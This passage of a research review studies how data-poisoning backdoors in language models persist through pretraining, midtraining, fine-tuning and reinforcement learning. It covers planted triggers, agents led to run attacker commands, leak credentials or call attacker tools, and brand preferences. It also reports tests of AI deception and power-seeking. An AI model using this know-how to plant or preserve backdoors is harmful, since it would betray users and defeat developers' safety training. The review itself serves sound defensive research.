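| Memorised texts, Wei and colleagues | First quarter of training | 36,000 steps, 75 billion tokens | Forgotten |
| A backdoor planted at step 35,000 of Pythia | First quarter of training | 108,000 steps, 226 billion tokens | Not measured |

### Chosen documents, early and late

The same question about timing applies to data meant to make a model safer. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web text to explain why it was harmful, and turned the worst of it into requests followed by refusals. One model saw this material from the start of training, another after 20% of training and a third after 60%. A fourth model trained only on safe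 text.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started seeing safety material 20% or 60% of the way through training gave harmful answers least often. They saw less of it than the model that had it from the beginning, so the amount can't explain why they did better, and timing itself probably mattered. But with a decoding method that discards continuations likely to be unsafe, the model that had the material from the beginning did best. The best starting point therefore depended on how Sam and colleagues tested the finished model, and the effect of when poison appears may also depend on the test.

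Late exposure does not always produce the most durable learning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry to see how much of the music they forgot. In one experiment, every model saw the music data exactly once, but the researchers varied what share of it they mixed into pretraining and saved the rest for the later music stage.

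The more music text Feng and colleagues mixed into pretraining, the worse the model predicted such text before the chemistry stage, but the better it did so afterwards. Models of 1 billion parameters also benefited from early exposure. The team proposes that mixing lets a model represent the material in specialised features that later training disturbs less. If that applies to backdoors, poison scattered through pretraining could look weaker than the same poison concentrated at the end, yet survive fine-tuning better. However, Feng and colleagues spread their "early" data across the whole of pretraining. Hubble's first-quarter texts were not repeated during the rest of pretraining, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

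*Alignment Pretraining* has a similar gap. Tice and colleagues compared models that saw documents about AI behaviour throughout training with models that saw them only late. Both groups saw 500 million tokens of these documents in the last phase before post-training. The comparison therefore measures what an extra 5 billion tokens of earlier exposure added, but it can't show how much of the effect of early exposure alone would remain.

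### Midtraining

That last phase is called midtraining. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. The data in this phase is more specialised, often including code, mathematics and instruction examples, mixed with some general pretraining text. Tice and colleagues followed 500 billion tokens of pretraining with 50 billion of midtraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) used 100 billion high-quality tokens, about 1% of them from an existing instruction dataset.

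The phase can be much larger in commercial models. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a phase that added a trillion high-quality tokens, 58% of them from the web. For Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model, 12.5% of the training tokens came in a final stage of this kind.

For poison that entered during ordinary pretraining, midtraining might act as a long stretch of clean training at the worst time for the attacker. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 16 times the longest clean follow-up that Souly and colleagues ran on Pythia. How much of the poison's effect this erases would depend on the learning rate, which developers handle differently. *ReMiT* (2026) describes an accelerated decay as typical of midtraining, which would protect an existing backdoor as the rate falls. Tice and colleagues instead "refreshed" the rate at the start of midtraining,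 which should allow the new data to overwrite more. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues, as its title says, for leaving out the decay in pretraining.

Midtraining could also help the attacker. Some developers reuse text that the model has already seen and give the better sources more weight. The survey describes one model for which reused text made up most of midtraining. A poison document that passes for good writing could then appear a second time late in training, when Hubble's texts had the strongest effect. Midtraining's instruction examples may also bring out a backdoor that the pretrained model hardly shows, as SFT did in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

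The main poisoning studies left out midtraining, so we don't know which of these effects is stronger. Hu and colleagues modelled their pipeline on the Olmo 3 recipe but went straight from pretraining on a single web corpus to SFT. Adding midtraining would take little compute at small scale. For a model with 600 million parameters, 10 billion tokens of midtraining take about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, a tenth of what its 100 billion tokens of pretraining took.

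## Can poisoning be tested inside a training run that is happening anyway?

A developer already paying for a large pretraining run can put a harmless backdoor into the data and check for it at the end. The poison documents replace a tiny share of the ordinary text, so the test adds almost nothing to the cost of training. The test also uses a real corpus, a full learning-rate schedule and real post-training, and no cheaper substitute reproduces all three.

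Zhang and colleagues urged developers to run such tests, an idea they credited to the technical report on Google's PaLM 2 model and a 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues. They wanted developers to plant benign backdoors at several poison rates and check which ones still work at the end of the whole training pipeline. The planted backdoors would also give researchers known targets for testing detection methods.

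Varying the amount of poison is the most useful part of the proposal. Suppose a developer plants 20 triggers in a run of 20 trillion tokens, five each at 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 documents per trigger. At 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the 72-model experiment of Souly and colleagues, the poison totals about 15.5 million tokens, less than a millionth of the corpus. The result would show roughly how many documents a backdoor needs at that scale. Two European groups have planted backdoors in runs of trillions of tokens, but each used only one poison count for its triggers.

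### Gaperon

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained over 15 months at Inria, a French public research institute. The team planted two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One was meant to switch the model's output from English to French and the other from English to German. Each poison document was ordinary English up to the trigger and French or German after it. The team spread 25,600 documents per trigger through the corpus, and the model saw each one once. The UK AI Security Institute, which also worked on the Souly experiments, supplied the poison.

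After training, Godey and colleagues tested the triggers on 1,000 web documents that were newer than the training data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Poison rate per trigger | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2,000 | 0.0017% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 4 trillion | 500 | 0.0013% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 2 trillion | 83 | 0.0025% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

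The three middle columns rest on an inference about units. Godey and colleagues list the poison's share of all tokens as 3.33, 2.5 and 5 × 10⁻⁵, under a heading that labels them percentages. If they are fractions, they fit about 100 million poison tokens in each of the corpora, which have 3, 4 and 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 poison tokens per poisoned document. If they are percentages, each poisoned document would have only about 20.

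The 24-billion-parameter run took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb, more than all 72 of Souly's models together. So backdoors can be implanted in runs of trillions of tokens. But the experiment used so much poison that we can infer little from it about how much an attacker would need. Each trigger had about 100 times the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly's models, and its poison rate was above 0.001%, the lowest at which Zhang's gibberish backdoor clearly worked. Gaperon's triggers should therefore have worked whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data.

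Recent exposure could also explain the backdoors in the finished models, since about 256 of the documents for each trigger fall in the last 1% of training. This may be why the smallest model, trained on 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, still switched language about 90% of the time.

Poisoning success rates rise with model size, but the 24-billion-parameter model also had the highest poison rate and by far the fewest training tokens per parameter. The comparison between the 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter models is better evidence that size matters, because poisoning succeeded more often in the larger model even though poison made up a smaller share of its training data.

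Godey and colleagues also planted 130 entries of invented knowledge from the study by Chang and colleagues, but left the results for future work.

### Checking a marked model without a clean twin

Nobody trained a second Gaperon without the poison. For a backdoor, the same model run without the trigger can partly serve as the control, since an English text rarely turns into French on its own. This comparison needs more care with a bilingual model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that disabling the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) most associated with French had little effect on the larger Gaperon models, while the equivalent test for German had a clear effect. They suggest that French is a default for these models because they trained on so much of it. As controls, they used ten fake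 Latin triggers per language, each with the same number of tokens as the real one.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) put the three words of the French trigger into every possible order to test how exactly the 8-billion-parameter model had learned it. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four of the other five worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 69.8% of the time. The model had learned a looser rule than the poison documents showed it, which a test with only the exact trigger would have missed. Shuffling the trigger's word pieces, however, produced almost none of the internal signal that leads to French.

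Kulumba and colleagues got inconsistent results with the German trigger, although Godey's team had measured 98.3% in the same model. Kulumba and colleagues attributed this to the small amount of German in the training data and left German out of their analysis. So even a simple marker can look more or less reliable depending on how researchers test it.

A model may also learn a harmless marker differently from the harmful behaviour it stands in for. Lasnier and colleagues ranked the attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and those that mattered most for ordinary text in the target language. The two top-ten lists shared about three to six heads, depending on the model and language. The backdoor seems to redirect an ability the model already has, so a behaviour that needs new abilities could take more poison. They leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components.

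The Gaperon models have already helped research on detection, the other purpose Zhang and colleagues had in mind. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise French from the model's internal activity. In many middle and late layers, the classifiers labelled triggered text as English, even though the signal that would produce French was present. A defence that looks for signs of the output language inside the model could miss such a backdoor.

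### Apertus

The largest run with planted poison was for Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens each. They estimate that the larger run took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about 330 times as many as Souly's largest model and about a fifteenth of 10²⁶.

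Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted far less poison than Godey's team. To teach a language switch, they wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, adds the trigger and gets an answer in German, and included each conversation twice. They also wrote 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon, which had to compete with correct information elsewhere in the corpus. They kept the amounts small, and chose behaviours that later training could easily overwrite, to avoid damaging a model they intended people to use.

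The timing is also much less favourable to the poison than in Gaperon. The poison could appear only in the first 9 trillion tokens of Apertus-70B's pretraining and the first 7 trillion of the 8-billion-parameter model's, which leaves 6 and 8 trillion tokens without it. The Hubble models had forgotten the texts from their first quarter of training after 75 billion more tokens, and the poison-free stretches here are at least 80 times as long. Post-training follows, and it never reinforces the planted behaviour.

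Souly's results suggest that the language switch should fail, since 100 documents were too few at every model size in the main experiment. In the 70-billion-parameter run, a poisoned document appears only about once per 90 billion tokens. If the backdoor fails, testing only the finished model would not show whether the model never learned the behaviour or learned it and later forgot it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can tell which happened by testing a checkpoint from the end of the poisoned stage. If the backdoor works, it would be strong evidence that so few documents can have a lasting effect at large scale.

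### Ten experiments in one run

A planted backdoor takes up so little of the training data that one run can include many experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten into a single run of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. The experiments covered topics including memorisation, leaked benchmark questions, mathematical reasoning and poisoning, and together changed 1.8% of the tokens. The run took 15 days on eight H100 chips. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

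The researchers needed little extra compute to get an unmodified model for comparison because the OLMo 2 developers had published their data and checkpoints. Their own model started from the same random weights as the official one and saw the same batches in the same order, apart from the text changed for the experiments. They lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000 of 100,000 steps, which the official run had not done at that point, so they resumed the official checkpoint from step 90,000 and lowered its rate in the same way. This baseline took a tenth as many steps as a full run, and any difference between the two models comes from the changed text.

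For poisoning, they used Zhang's code to plant the prompt-repeating backdoor at a rate of 0.1% and the gibberish backdoor at 0.01%, with a different trigger for each. Both backdoors worked, and the model behaved much like its unpoisoned counterpart when the triggers were absent. The prompt-repeating attack worked even at 179 million parameters. However, they tested the models straight after pretraining, while Zhang's main results came after SFT and DPO. The replication confirms that models learn these backdoors but does not test whether the backdoors persist through post-training.

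Bordt and Pawelczyk count all eight earlier findings they tested as reproduced because the same conclusions held, even though the numbers did not always match. In one earlier study, a model completed about 40% of a set of passages word for word although it had never seen them in full. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74.4%. The gap might come from the newer model design, the different data or the other nine experiments in the same run, and a single run is not enough to tell which. Shared runs therefore seem more reliable for showing whether an effect exists than for measuring its size.

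### Do the experiments disturb each other?

Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if adding others does not change the distribution of an experiment's outcome. In the short resumed runs that served as their preliminary check, they trained on one experiment's data at a time and measured the outcomes of all ten. Each result is

effect of experiment j on outcome i = outcome i after training with j's data − outcome i after training without it

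If the experiments are independent, each should affect only its own outcome. Finally, the researchers trained on the data from all ten at once and compared the effects with those from training on each experiment's data separately.

To show that the method can detect interference, they tried it on standard benchmarks, where training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference among their own ten experiments. But the test has the weaknesses of any short resumed run and could miss an interaction that builds up slowly over 100,000 steps.

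Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments are more likely to interfere with each other if they target similar behaviour. When Bouger and colleagues trained models to ignore one backdoor, others sometimes weakened too. In the Gaperon models, Lasnier and colleagues found that the French and German triggers rely partly on the same attention heads, so the two results in each row of the table above may not be independent. A model with 20 triggers might learn a general habit of obeying strange phrases, so each trigger would need fewer documents than it would alone. Researchers could check this cheaply by comparing small models trained with one trigger to small models trained with 20.

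### One run and one model to release

Planting five triggers at each poison count in a single run shows how much results vary between triggers, but not between runs, because all the triggers share the model's random starting weights and much of its data order. Success rates can vary widely between seeds, as they did in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, and a developer is unlikely to repeat a frontier run to measure this variation.

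Behaviours without a trigger also need another kind of control. If a model prefers one brand, developers cannot tell from its ordinary answers whether the poison caused the preference. They could draw up a set of brand pairs or false facts, plant a random half, and use the rest for comparison. The Apertus team used a similar design to study memorisation, and it would also suit poison. They took documents about 100 fictional events, repeated different groups of them 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and kept one group out of training.

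Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that developers avoid such experiments mainly because they fear harming the model. Their results suggest the harm is small. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments had not touched, the model with the experiments scored 55.15% and a counterpart trained without them scored 55.51%, a difference of 36 questions. The experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens, more than 20,000 times the share in the 20-trigger plan.

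Persuading a company to release a model with a backdoor it planted itself is probably harder. A backdoor that switches the model's language is a nuisance at worst, but one that makes it write insecure code would be dangerous. Kulumba and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that training on harmful triggers can worsen a model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. Developers can therefore plant only mild behaviours in products, and those may need less poison than harmful ones. They could also measure the markers and then, before release, try to train them away as Bouger and colleagues did.

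## How much of post-training has to be reproduced?

Many of the experiments so far stopped at the end of pretraining, but users only interact with a model after post-training. To test whether a backdoor would survive post-training, researchers put small poisoned models through a shortened version of SFT, preference training and RL. The table lists the main post-training pipelines used after poisoned pretraining or fine-tuning, roughly from shortest to longest.

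| Study | SFT | Preference training | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Up to 1,000 corrective examples | None | None |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | 52,000 general examples, then 2,000 corrective ones | None | None |
| Graf and colleagues | Chat and safety examples, two passes | None | None |
| Hu and colleagues | 144,000 examples, five passes | 9,369 pairs, three passes | 200 tasks, ten passes |
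| Tice and colleagues | 2.15 million conversations, two passes | 270,000 pairs | None |

Post-training takes little compute at this scale. Hu and colleagues pretrained their 4-billion-parameter model for 4.5 days on 16 H200 data-centre chips, or about 1,700 chip-hours. SFT, DPO and RL together took about 100 more, so skipping a stage saves little compute. It is harder to imitate the post-training of commercial developers, who run far more RL and rarely publish their data in full.

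### Training directly against the backdoor

Souly and colleagues ran the shortest pipeline. Their backdoor made a model switch from English to German, so German text stood in for harmful output. Safety training teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. As an equivalent, they put together 2,000 examples that teach a model to answer in English even when the question is in German, and they call fine-tuning on them simulated alignment.

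They tested it on two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poison examples among 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor sharply, and 100 or more cut the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. Pythia-6.9B had been poisoned when its pretraining was resumed. They first taught it to follow instructions, then trained it on the corrective examples for 250 steps. Its attack success rate fell almost to zero, with or without the instruction training.

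In GPT-3.5-turbo, undoing the backdoor took about as many examples as planting it. But the test favours the developer by assuming they know exactly which behaviour to train against. That assumption is fair for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because developers train against harmful answers anyway. It is much less fair for a planted command or a preferred brand, which ordinary post-training data may never contradict.

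The correction is also too broad for a commercial developer to use, because it suppresses an ability that many users want. A model trained this way would answer German customers in English.

The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to remove. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely adjusts only a small number of weights, which would make a backdoor planted through it easier to overwrite. The Pythia backdoor came from a short burst of dense poison. The team concludes that SFT may be effective against backdoors, but says it did not assess whether they persist through realistic post-training.

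### A brand preference after ordinary fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues did not aim their SFT at the planted behaviour, a preference for one brand over another. They fine-tuned every model on the same general chat and safety data, with no poison in it. Their result can be expressed as the share of the planted preference that remains:

share retained = shift towards the attacker's brand after SFT / shift before SFT

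Both shifts are measured against a clean model of the same size. The table gives the share retained at each poison rate.

| Parameters | 0.1% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.001% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150 million | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 14% | 18% | 21% |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the preference after SFT, and the two largest kept under 15%. Models of all five sizes had shifted by about the same amount before SFT, so the larger models lost more of the preference during it.

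Individual cells are unreliable because the test had only 60 questions, so one question is worth 1.7 points. The difference between 4% and 14% in the first column comes from about one question. The small models' high percentages in the last column mean little because those models had shifted by only 3.0 to 6.5 points to begin with. The poison rate also stopped mattering in the largest model, where shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points remained across a hundredfold range of rates.

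Some of the apparent loss of the preference after SFT may come from a change in question format. Before SFT, Graf and colleagues asked the questions in the same format as the poison documents. Afterwards they used the chat template from SFT, which did not appear in the poison documents. A model that had tied the preference to the original format would score lower on the second test even if SFT had erased nothing. If larger models tie behaviours more closely to formats, that alone could produce the trend. Asking the fine-tuned models the questions in both formats would settle this with little extra work.

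The team also tried poison with the conversation markers removed. The largest model shifted by 18.2 points before SFT and was 0.3 points below the clean model after it, while the smallest kept about half of its 17.7-point shift. So the trend does not depend on one style of poison, but this variant also changed format between the two tests.

### A command planted in an agent

Hu and colleagues built the most complete pipeline that starts from poisoned pretraining. They turned models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters into agents that write commands for the command line. Their main SFT data was half command-line examples and half general instructions, and they added about 15,000 safe answers to sensitive requests. They ran DPO on safety preferences. In RL, the models made ten passes over 200 command-line tasks, with 16 attempts per task in each pass, or about 32,000 attempts in total. A program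 checked the results.

The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. Documents that stated the behaviour as a fact in ordinary prose worked far better than documents that showed it in imitation conversations, so the results below are for the prose documents. One backdoor used a rare string as its trigger, and the other used everyday text that appears in users' own requests.

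Averaged over three seeds, pass@32 after RL rose with model size for both triggers. At 4 billion parameters it reached 92.7% with the everyday trigger but only 10.5% with the rare string.

The backdoors mostly became visible only after SFT, which used clean data and taught the models the conversation format of the test. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare string triggered the backdoor on 0.4% of prompts after pretraining and on 13.1% after SFT. The pretrained model also scored about zero on harmless command-line tasks, and what a model learned from the poison can't affect which command it writes until it can answer a request with a command.

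A low score before SFT is therefore poor evidence about what a model has learned. Of the three 4-billion-parameter models with the everyday trigger, one scored 1.3% before SFT and another scored 85.0%, but all three scored between 83.8% and 97.7% afterwards. For the same reason, we can't calculate the share retained for these backdoors as we can for Graf's. To do that, we would have to test the pretrained model in the format of the poison documents.

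The stages after SFT changed the results little. For the everyday trigger at 4 billion parameters, pass@32 was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. DPO was a weak test because it ran for only about 220 steps at a fortieth of the SFT learning rate. RL made the models much better at writing commands, but it lasted only about 60 batches of tasks.

Weaker backdoors lost more of their effect during RL. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rare-string trigger worked on 6.9% of prompts before RL and 4.0% after it. Longer RL might remove weak backdoors that survived this short run, although the differences between seeds are larger than that drop.

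### Thirty-two attempts or one

Besides pass@32, Hu and colleagues report pass@1, the share of single replies that contained the command. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command in one reply, the two measures would be related by

pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

The table compares the real scores after RL with what this formula predicts from pass@1.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@32 predicted by the formula |
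|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday text | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 20% |
| Everyday text | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| Everyday text | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 3% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 12% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 44% |

The real scores are lower than the formula predicts because some prompts produce the command often and others hardly ever do, so repeating a prompt that failed helps less than the formula implies. Averaging over seeds with different success rates explains part of the gap. For the everyday trigger at 1.7 billion parameters, applying the formula to each seed separately gives about 74%, still above the 51.9% the models reached.

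Pass@32 also makes models of different sizes look more alike. With the everyday trigger, the largest model's score is about seven times the smallest model's on pass@32 and about 70 times on pass@1. An attacker with many tries will sometimes succeed against either model, but a user who meets the trigger once is at much greater risk with the largest.

Hu and colleagues chose pass@32 because a deployed agent meets a trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@32 is therefore a good measure of whether an attack is worth trying, but pass@1 is better for comparison with other studies, most of which score a single reply. At pass@1, their best backdoor works about half the time, and the rare string works less than 2% of the time.

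Scores vary between seeds, which makes the trend with size less clear. With the everyday trigger, every 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on pass@32 than every 1.7-billion one. But the 1.7-billion models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and the lowest of them scored below the best 0.6-billion model, which reached 30.6%. With the rare string, the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap, though the worst 4-billion model, at 3.8%, scored slightly higher than the best 0.6-billion one, at 3.6%.

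### Why do 500,000 poison tokens do so little here?

Hu and colleagues lowered the poison rate for the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model to find the least poison that would work. They started from the highest-scoring seed, which scored 20.0% against an average of 10.5%, so the fall at lower rates looks steeper than it would from a typical seed. With 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, pass@32 after RL was 1.4% in a single run.

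The 1.4% is 14 of the 1,000 test prompts. Pass@1 was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 replies. The model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny. A run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

Yet Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 420,000 poison tokens, though they tested before any post-training. The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that post-training did not remove most of Hu's command backdoor. Their gibberish backdoor still worked after SFT and DPO with about a million poison tokens, whereas Hu's command hardly appeared with ten million.

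The difference in behaviour therefore probably accounts for much of the gap. Any random text counts as gibberish, but the other attack requires a model to reproduce one particular command, including the attacker's address, in a kind of conversation that the poison documents never contained. The two pipelines also differ in their data and scoring, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the behaviour's difficulty. It does suggest that researchers can't estimate how much poison a command needs by testing gibberish and then adjusting for post-training.

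### Do backdoors last better in larger models?

Graf's larger models lost more of the planted preference in SFT, while Hu's larger models carried out the planted command more often after RL. If the first trend continued to frontier models, post-training would remove most poison, but if the second did, frontier models would be the easiest targets. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in several important ways.

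One difference is that Graf's preference has no trigger, so it affects ordinary questions and answers, which are what SFT trains on. Even if no fine-tuning example mentions the brands, the examples change how the model answers questions of that general kind. Hu's triggers should rarely or never occur in the fine-tuning data, so SFT has few chances to change the response to them.

SFT also helped the attacker in Hu's experiment by teaching the models to write commands, without which the planted behaviour could not appear. Larger models are likely to learn that skill better. SFT could also weaken the backdoor. Graf and colleagues only compared the probabilities of two answers, which requires no new skill, so in their experiment SFT could only weaken the preference.

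The studies also scaled data differently. Hu's smallest model saw far more tokens per parameter than the largest, which may have made the small model's backdoor less likely to survive fine-tuning and so exaggerated the benefit of size. Graf and colleagues kept tokens per parameter fixed. Their largest model saw 20 times as many poison tokens as their smallest and still kept less of the preference, so a shortage of poison can't explain their trend.

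The two teams also measured different things. Graf's percentages compare each model with itself before SFT, while Hu's are success rates at the end of the pipeline. A large model could lose more of its backdoor than a small model and still end up with a stronger one, if it had learned the backdoor better in pretraining.

The effect of model size is no clearer for backdoors planted by fine-tuning. In the sleeper agents study, these backdoors persisted better in larger models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, with a backdoor that made them send private credentials to an attacker. At the start, all three did so on 100% of triggered prompts. After 3,000 steps of clean SFT on solved programming tasks, the rates were 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively.

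The three models come from two different families, so they are not a clean test of the effect of size. Each was tested on only 100 prompts, too few to distinguish 8% from 7%. Still, a tenfold increase in size did not obviously make the backdoors more persistent. Overall, the evidence does not support a general rule that larger models either keep or lose their backdoors. The coverage of the fine-tuning data may matter more than model size.

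### Which kinds of safety training matter?

DPO, a form of preference training, left Hu's backdoor almost untouched, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training (2026)* reports that clean DPO switched one off. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught refusals. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, about 90 examples, made the attack work on over 90% of triggered prompts. After DPO on a standard set of harmlessness preferences, the models responded similarly to prompts with and without the trigger.

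Hu and colleagues took their safety preferences from the same collection. The results probably differ because the backdoors do different things. Harmlessness preferences directly counter a backdoor that undoes refusals, because they reward refusing the same kinds of request, but they don't address which command an agent writes for a routine task. The backdoor that DPO switched off also came from a brief round of SFT, which may have left it shallower than one learned over a whole pretraining run, and Hu's DPO was very gentle.

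Tice and colleagues, who ran the largest SFT and DPO stages of any of these studies, found the same pattern. Their SFT data included 150,000 safety examples, and their DPO data included 26,000 safety pairs. The model whose pretraining included extra stories about well-behaved AI kept most of its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for the baseline.

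Without that instruction, post-training made the model slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to their safety data, which mostly covers misuse such as toxic or dangerous requests, while their test scenarios involve an AI that deceives people or seeks power. If they are right, even a fairly large amount of safety training has little effect on behaviour it does not cover, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted can't be sure the training covers it.

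### What longer reinforcement learning might do

None of the pipelines that began with pretraining included RL at the scale frontier developers use. Tice and colleagues left out several methods that they describe as common at frontier laboratories: RL with automatically checked rewards, training in extended reasoning, deliberative alignment (training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers), and constitutional AI (training a model with feedback based on a set of written principles). Hu's pipeline included some RL with checked rewards, but only on 200 tasks that each take a single command.

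Two studies from late 2026 ran longer or more realistic RL on models that already had a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues trained their coding agents with 150 steps of RL on 1,600 programming tasks, rewarding them for fixing the problem. The backdoors that remained after SFT barely changed, going from 8% to 7% in the 3-billion-parameter model, staying at 20% in the 7-billion one and going from 7% to 8% in the 30-billion one.

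In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the task, the rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%. That is six more successes in 100 prompts, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the increase is reproducible. They also point to a 2025 study by Boisvert and colleagues, in which RL made agents better at their tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged. Clean RL of this kind seems neither to remove a backdoor nor to strengthen it much.

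RL can greatly strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour earns reward. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the SFT data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to teach them to call an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After SFT, the attack succeeded on 0% to 0.2% of inputs, which most researchers would record as a failure. After RL with clean data and an unmodified reward, it succeeded on 40% to 98% of inputs like those in training and on 13% to 30% of new ones.

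The attacker could set up the tool to return correct answers every time, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. RL needs only a few such calls to start reinforcing the behavior. If a model makes 16 attempts at each task, as Hu's models did, and calls the tool in 0.2% of attempts, about 3% of tasks will include at least one call. Those attempts tend to score best, so training makes further calls more likely. The tool's answers during RL could also give the model biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained when it no longer called the tool.

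This is a serious problem for the shortened pipelines. Researchers who stop after SFT and find a success rate near zero would normally conclude that the attack failed, but they could be wrong if the behaviour helps a model score well, as consulting a convenient source of answers does. This is less of a worry for Hu's command, because running an attacker's script does not solve a command-line task, so RL does not reinforce it.

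The evidence that RL amplifies poisoning comes from poisoned SFT data, which can teach a model to use a tool in the format it will use during RL. It is unclear whether documents scattered through pretraining could leave even the faint tendency that RL needs. Poison documents that described a useful-looking tool, instead of a harmful command, would test whether RL can amplify pretraining poison in the same way. The experiment is feasible at small scale. RL took Hu's 4-billion-parameter model about 36 chip-hours, so ten times as much would take about 360, or roughly a fifth of its pretraining compute.

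## How much poison would get through filtering, deduplication and rewriting?

Most of the experiments so far assumed that the poison had already reached the training data. Zhang and colleagues added their poisoned documents to text sampled from Dolma, a public dataset, so the poison skipped the cleaning that Dolma's makers had already done. *Dolma* (2024) describes how they removed duplicate pages, filtered for quality and content, and then removed repeated paragraphs.

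To estimate the risk from the open web, we need the inclusion probability, the chance that a text planted on a web page ends up in the final training data. The number of times a model sees the poison is then roughly

poison exposures ≈ poisoned pages × inclusion probability × average repeats of each surviving page

The last factor matters because some developers train on their best text more than once.

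### From crawl to training data

*Olmo 3* gives the number of documents left after each cleaning step. The team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, the last from December 2024. They extracted the text from each page's code and dropped pages that were blocklisted, too short or too long, not in English, or full of symbols, spam or repetition. After three rounds of deduplication, classifiers sorted the remaining pages by topic and scored their quality, and the team decided how much of each group to use.

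| Step | Web documents left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion | |
| Rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 33% |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 77% |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 99% |
| Choosing by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | 33% |

Only about 1.2% of the crawled documents remained at the end. A given page had a better chance of surviving than that, because many of the discarded documents were duplicates of pages the team kept one copy of. When near-duplicate removal found several versions of a page, it kept the most recent, which would include any text added between crawls.

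The chosen web pages supplied 4.51 trillion tokens. If they were about as long as the pages in the full pool, each one appeared 1.7 times in training on average. The team repeated the highest-rated pages up to seven times, so poison on one of them could appear in training several times.

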